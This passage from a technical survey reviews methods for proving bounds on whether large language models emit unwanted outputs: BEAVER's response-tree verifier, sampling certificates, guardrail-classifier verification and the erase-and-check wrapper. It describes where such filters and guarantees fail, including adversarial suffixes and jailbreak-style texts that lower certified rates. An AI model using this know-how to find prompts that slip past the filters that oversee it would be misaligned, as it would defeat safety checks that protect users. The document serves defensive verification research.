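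They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, following a proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. To make such an estimate, one assumes that quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors of 0.01 each, a worst-case proof succeeds only if the explained part of the margin is below −10. If the explained part is −2 and the signs of the errors are independent, the probability that the errors outweigh it is roughly one in ten billion.

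Even at that probability, we would expect about 10³⁸ prompts of ten tokens to elicit the output, because a model with Falcon's vocabulary has 10⁴⁸ such prompts. If the explained part is −5, the probability falls below 10⁻⁵⁴ and we would expect no prompt to elicit it. The heuristic can therefore be useful even against someone who searches all the prompts, and it needs only half the margin of the worst-case proof. But it assumes that the errors are independent. They all come from the same weights and respond to the same tokens, so some prompts may push many of them in the same direction, and an attacker would look for those prompts.

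## Guarantees about fewer prompts or about probabilities

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model never produces a given output when more than two or three prompt tokens are free, unless the last layer excludes one of the output's tokens. Weaker guarantees already exist for models with billions of parameters. Some cover every response to a single prompt, some cover most prompts drawn at random from a distribution, and others cover a filter around the model instead of the model itself.

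### One prompt and all its responses

Under greedy decoding, a prompt has only one response, so running the model once shows whether that response is acceptable. If the model samples, one prompt can lead to a huge number of responses, and the probability of getting an unacceptable one is the sum of the probabilities of all the unacceptable ones. The responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it.

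Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a verifier that explores this tree. It uses a checker, a program that decides whether a complete response is acceptable. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved nodes, starting with the empty response, and repeatedly picks the most probable one. If that response is incomplete, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations, which join the list. If it is complete, the checker classifies it. Let A be the total probability of the responses found acceptable so far, and B that of the responses found unacceptable. Then

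B ≤ P(unacceptable response) ≤ 1 − A

Both limits are valid at every step because the lower limit is calculated as if all the remaining probability in the unresolved nodes were acceptable, and the upper limit as if none of it were.

In a toy example, a model writes a command in response to a request to list some files, and the checker rejects commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs, the verifier has found acceptable commands with a total probability of 0.58 and a deletion command with a probability of 0.09. The probability of an unacceptable command is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. If the checker can reject a command from its first word, the lower limit rises to 0.17.

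The verifier stops when no unresolved node has a probability above a tolerance ε. By the earlier counting argument, fewer than 1/ε partial responses of any given length can have a probability above ε, so the verifier needs fewer than L/ε runs for responses of at most L tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one node per run reaches the tolerance in fewer runs. However, if many nodes are below the tolerance, their total probability can still be large.

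The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with a system prompt that encouraged the model to misbehave. Responses had at most 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an unacceptable response was above 10%, and as safe otherwise. For toxic text, the verifier proved 54 prompts risky and 142 safe for Qwen3-4B, and could not classify the other 104. For Llama-3.3-70B, it proved 279 risky and one safe. With 32 prompts sharing the hardware, the toxicity and code tasks took less than five seconds per prompt.

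A simpler method samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, but it wastes effort on responses it has already drawn. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as this method did, with less than a quarter of the runs.

These are proofs about full-size models, but "safe" still allows one bad response in ten, and stricter thresholds seem to need much more computation. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 50 times as many runs and reduced the average gap between the limits only from 0.27 to 0.18. The tool also drops unlikely tokens to save memory and counts their probability as unresolved. That unresolved probability averaged about 2% for toxic text and insecure code, so the tool is far from proving that such outputs have a probability below one in a million.

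Long responses are another problem, because the tree grows with every token. For models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled some reasoning and then bounded only the answer that followed it. Such a guarantee does not cover other reasoning the model could have written. For one such model, 164 of the sampled pieces of reasoning had draft code that passed the checker, but the answer was provably risky after 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

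If the unwanted output is one particular string, its probability is a product of r numbers, so no tree is needed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) deals with near copies of a passage, which differ from it in at most a few positions. A branch that already has too many differences can never become a near copy, so the upper limit can exclude it. This should give tighter limits than for toxic text, where almost any sentence could still turn toxic. The paper's simpler upper limit, which includes branches with too many differences, is often too loose to be useful.

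### Limits from one side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree only for harmful responses. They average the model's hidden vectors over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference as a direction that indicates harm. The search prioritizes probable nodes whose vectors point that way. Whenever it finds a harmful response, it adds that response's probability to a lower limit. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the limit is still valid.

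For an upper limit, they rely on sampling. If none of n independent samples is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, gives

p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. At 95% confidence this is about 3.7/n. Unlike the heuristic estimates discussed earlier, it needs no assumption about how errors inside the model combine.

In a test on Microsoft's Phi-4, a budget of 1,000 tokens gave an upper limit of 26%, which corresponds to 12 harmless samples. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The true probability could be anywhere between these limits, which are 13 orders of magnitude apart. The lower limit proves that harmful responses exist where sampling found none, but it can never show that a prompt is safe.

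The second phase of the algorithm, as printed, extends promising responses to full length but never removes one after counting it, so it could count the same response twice. The code presumably does remove them, since the search would otherwise get stuck. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm and compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts, using Gemma-3-12B. Their version proved 20 of the prompts risky, and BEAVER proved 47.

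### What a model checker leaves out

Model checkers are programs that verify statements such as "the probability of ever reaching an error is below 1%" about systems with many possible states. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, turn the tree of responses into such a system. At each step, their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a fixed limit. It stops extending a response after L tokens. For each partial response it extends, the tool groups the discarded tokens into a separate end state and does not examine the text that could follow them.

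With α = 0.8 and five tokens, which are typical settings in their tests, the retained responses may have a total probability of only 0.8⁵, or 33%. The total can be even smaller if the cap on the number of tokens kept at each step excludes some that α would have retained. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) notes that such a cap alone leaves the coverage unknown. A single token may have 99% of the probability, but if all tokens were equally likely, 15 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would have only 0.03%.

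LLMCHECKER reports a probability of zero that Gemma-7B continues "The player won because" with text that leans towards one gender. This means only that no retained continuation does so. The tool could give a sound upper bound by treating every such end state as a possible violation, as BEAVER does with the tokens it drops. The method is also slow. Building and checking the system for Llama-2-7b and five new tokens took over nine hours.

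### A distribution of prompts

Sampling prompts instead of responses gives guarantees about many prompts at once. To certify bias this way, Chaudhary and colleagues start with prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, put the same random text in front of each, and use a program to check whether the responses treat the groups differently. From 50 random texts, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of unbiased responses. This takes one or two minutes and works even for models that can only be queried, such as GPT-4.

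The result depends on the distribution. On prompts about professions, GPT-4's average interval was 92% to 100% with random tokens in front, but 80% to 96% with altered versions of texts known to get around safety training. The certificate is also only as reliable as the judge, which agreed with people in 76% of cases in this test.

Even if all 50 samples pass, the interval starts at 92.9%, so up to 7% of the prompts may fail. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework of the same kind, gives the example of claiming that responses are safe with at least 99% probability. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes 368 samples without a failure, the same number as in *GenCtrl*.

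Random sampling can easily miss a rare eliciting prompt. Suppose the random text has four tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, and exactly one of the 6.4 × 10¹⁸ possible texts elicits the unwanted output. The chance that 50 samples include that text is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸. To rule it out statistically, the upper limit on the probability of the unwanted output must fall below one in 6.4 × 10¹⁸, which takes 3.7 times as many samples as there are texts. Testing every text once would be quicker and would leave no doubt. Chaudhary and colleagues accordingly describe their certificates as covering average behaviour.

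Among 250 certificates issued at 95% confidence, as many as a dozen intervals can be expected to be wrong. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) accounts for this when choosing among N candidate instructions for a language model that screens prompts. It divides the permitted error probability by N before bounding how often each candidate misses an attack. The bound holds for whichever candidate is chosen, but only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test set.

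Wadhwa and colleagues combine both kinds of sampling guarantee with their tree search. They draw 300 prompts at random, verify each one, and compute an interval for the share that the verifier can prove risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their email task are risky for every model. The upper end of the interval is less useful, because open prompts may be risky too. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, it is 23%, but it rises to 58% if every open prompt counts as risky. The code task doesn't need statistics, because its distribution has only 4,096 prompts and the verifier could check them all in about five hours at the measured speed.

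### From a region inside a filter to prompts

Many services screen prompts with a separate classifier before passing them to the main model. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) verifies the last step of three such classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier's transformer turns a prompt into one vector x. The last step computes w·x + b, maps the result to a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

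They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each filter and drew a rotated box around the resulting vectors. The interval rule gives the exact lowest score in the box when applied in the box's own coordinates. If that score is above the threshold, the filter blocks every prompt whose vector lies in the box. Every box failed this test, including smaller boxes around groups of similar prompts.

The failures are weak evidence about unseen prompts. Kezins and colleagues found that some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.07, below every threshold they used. A box that contains the vector of such a prompt must fail, and running those prompts would have revealed the same mistakes. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn other points in a box back into text, so it is unknown whether any prompt produces them.

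They also fitted normal distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless test prompts, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold, BERT reached 100% after rounding, although some known toxic prompts scored below that threshold. So the percentage describes the fitted distribution and is not a guarantee about actual prompts.

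Even a successful box would not prove that all prompts of a given kind produce vectors inside it. For Llama, the single box contained the vectors of only 23% of toxic prompts that had not been used to build it. Covering all prompts of some kind would require computing a region guaranteed to contain all their vectors, which again means bounding every layer of the transformer.

### Filters that do cover every added token

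Some wrappers are designed to avoid this difficulty. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents erase-and-check, a wrapper that protects a filter against text added to a harmful prompt. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with the last 1 to d tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful prompt, the wrapper also blocks that prompt with up to d tokens added to the end, because one of the versions it checks is the harmful prompt itself.

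For 20 added tokens this takes 21 checks, however large the vocabulary is. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so the wrapper provably blocks at least that share after any such addition. If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, the wrapper has to try many more ways of erasing tokens. It also can't help with a harmful prompt that the filter doesn't recognise, and a short prompt of free tokens may contain no recognisable request.

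*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) filters responses instead. It trains a small guide model G only on text about the service's intended subject. The main model L proposes a response y to a prompt x, and the wrapper accepts it only if

(1/r) log(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ c

where r is the number of tokens in y and c is a chosen limit. If the response fails, the main model tries again, up to T times in all. An accepted y must have L(y|x) ≤ e^(cr) G(y), so the wrapped system produces y with a probability of at most

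T · e^(cr) · G(y)

The guide model does not take the prompt as input, so this limit holds for every prompt of any length. Suppose y has 20 tokens, e^c is 100 and T is 1. The limit is 10⁻²⁰ if the guide gives each token a probability of one in a thousand, but at one in fifty it is above 1 and useless. The method suits outputs that are far from the service's subject, but a harmful command that resembles the guide's training data may get a high probability. As with the output filters that Feng and Stiller discuss, the guarantee applies to the wrapped system and does not hold if someone runs the model without the wrapper.

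### Extending the guarantees to all short prompts

The table compares what the methods cover. Only the last row covers every prompt.

| Method | Prompts covered | Outputs covered | Guarantee | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues, BEAVER | one | any class a checker can decide, tested up to 32 tokens | proved lower and upper limits on probability | up to 70 billion parameters |
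| Nazeri and colleagues, tree search | one | harmful responses of up to 128 tokens | proved lower limit on probability | up to 14 billion |
| Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, LLMCHECKER | one | likely continuations of up to 10 tokens | exact probability, for retained continuations only | up to 7 billion |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | a random distribution | biased responses | limits with 95% confidence | any, including GPT-4 |
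| Kezins and colleagues, boxes | those whose vectors lie in the box | the filter's verdict | proof about the last step, but every box failed | up to 8 billion |
| *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* | a recognised prompt plus up to d tokens | the filter's verdict | proof for the wrapped filter | any |
| *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* | all | each string separately | proved upper limit on probability, for the wrapped system | any |

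The most direct extension of BEAVER is to run it on every prompt. BEAVER averages 4.7 seconds per prompt on the code task. At that speed, checking every prompt with one free token from a vocabulary of 150,000 would take about eight days on one GPU, and two free tokens would take over 3,000 years.

Over-approximation could in principle handle many prompts in one tree. The verifier would give each next token a range of probabilities that is valid for a whole cell of prompts. At each node it would then find the worst case among all probabilities that lie within these ranges and add up to one. That calculation is easy, but the ranges would be too loose because they depend on the same logit bounds that become useless after a few dozen layers. The method would also be slow. The code task took an average of 1,138 runs per prompt. If each run became a forward bound computation on Llama 3.1 8B, at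 the 20 seconds estimated earlier, a single cell would take over six hours. LLMCHECKER would need the same ranges and a sound way to account for the continuations it discards. The tree search of Nazeri and colleagues could use lower limits on the token probabilities to show that a whole cell of prompts is unsafe, but it could not prove that a cell contains no unsafe prompts.

Sampling can help plan a proof. Before running a verifier for a month on 130,000 combinations of cells, one could draw 100 at random and see how many it certifies. If it fails on most of them, the full proof is hopeless with that method. If it certifies nearly all, running the remaining prompts one by one may be feasible. For example, if bounds covered all but a millionth of GPT-2's three-token prompts, the other 130 million would take about two minutes at a million runs per second. If one only sampled those remaining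 prompts, an untested one could still elicit the output.

For a filter, over-approximation would have to supply the region that Kezins and colleagues build from examples. The last step would then be exact and take almost no computation. A filter may be a better target than the main model because it has only one score to bound and can be much smaller. Its developers can also train it to be easy to verify without making the main model worse. But besides proving that the filter blocks some prompts, someone must still prove that the main model does not produce the output for any prompt that might get through. An operator can make that second proof much easier by letting through only prompts from a fixed list, short enough that the model can be run on every one.
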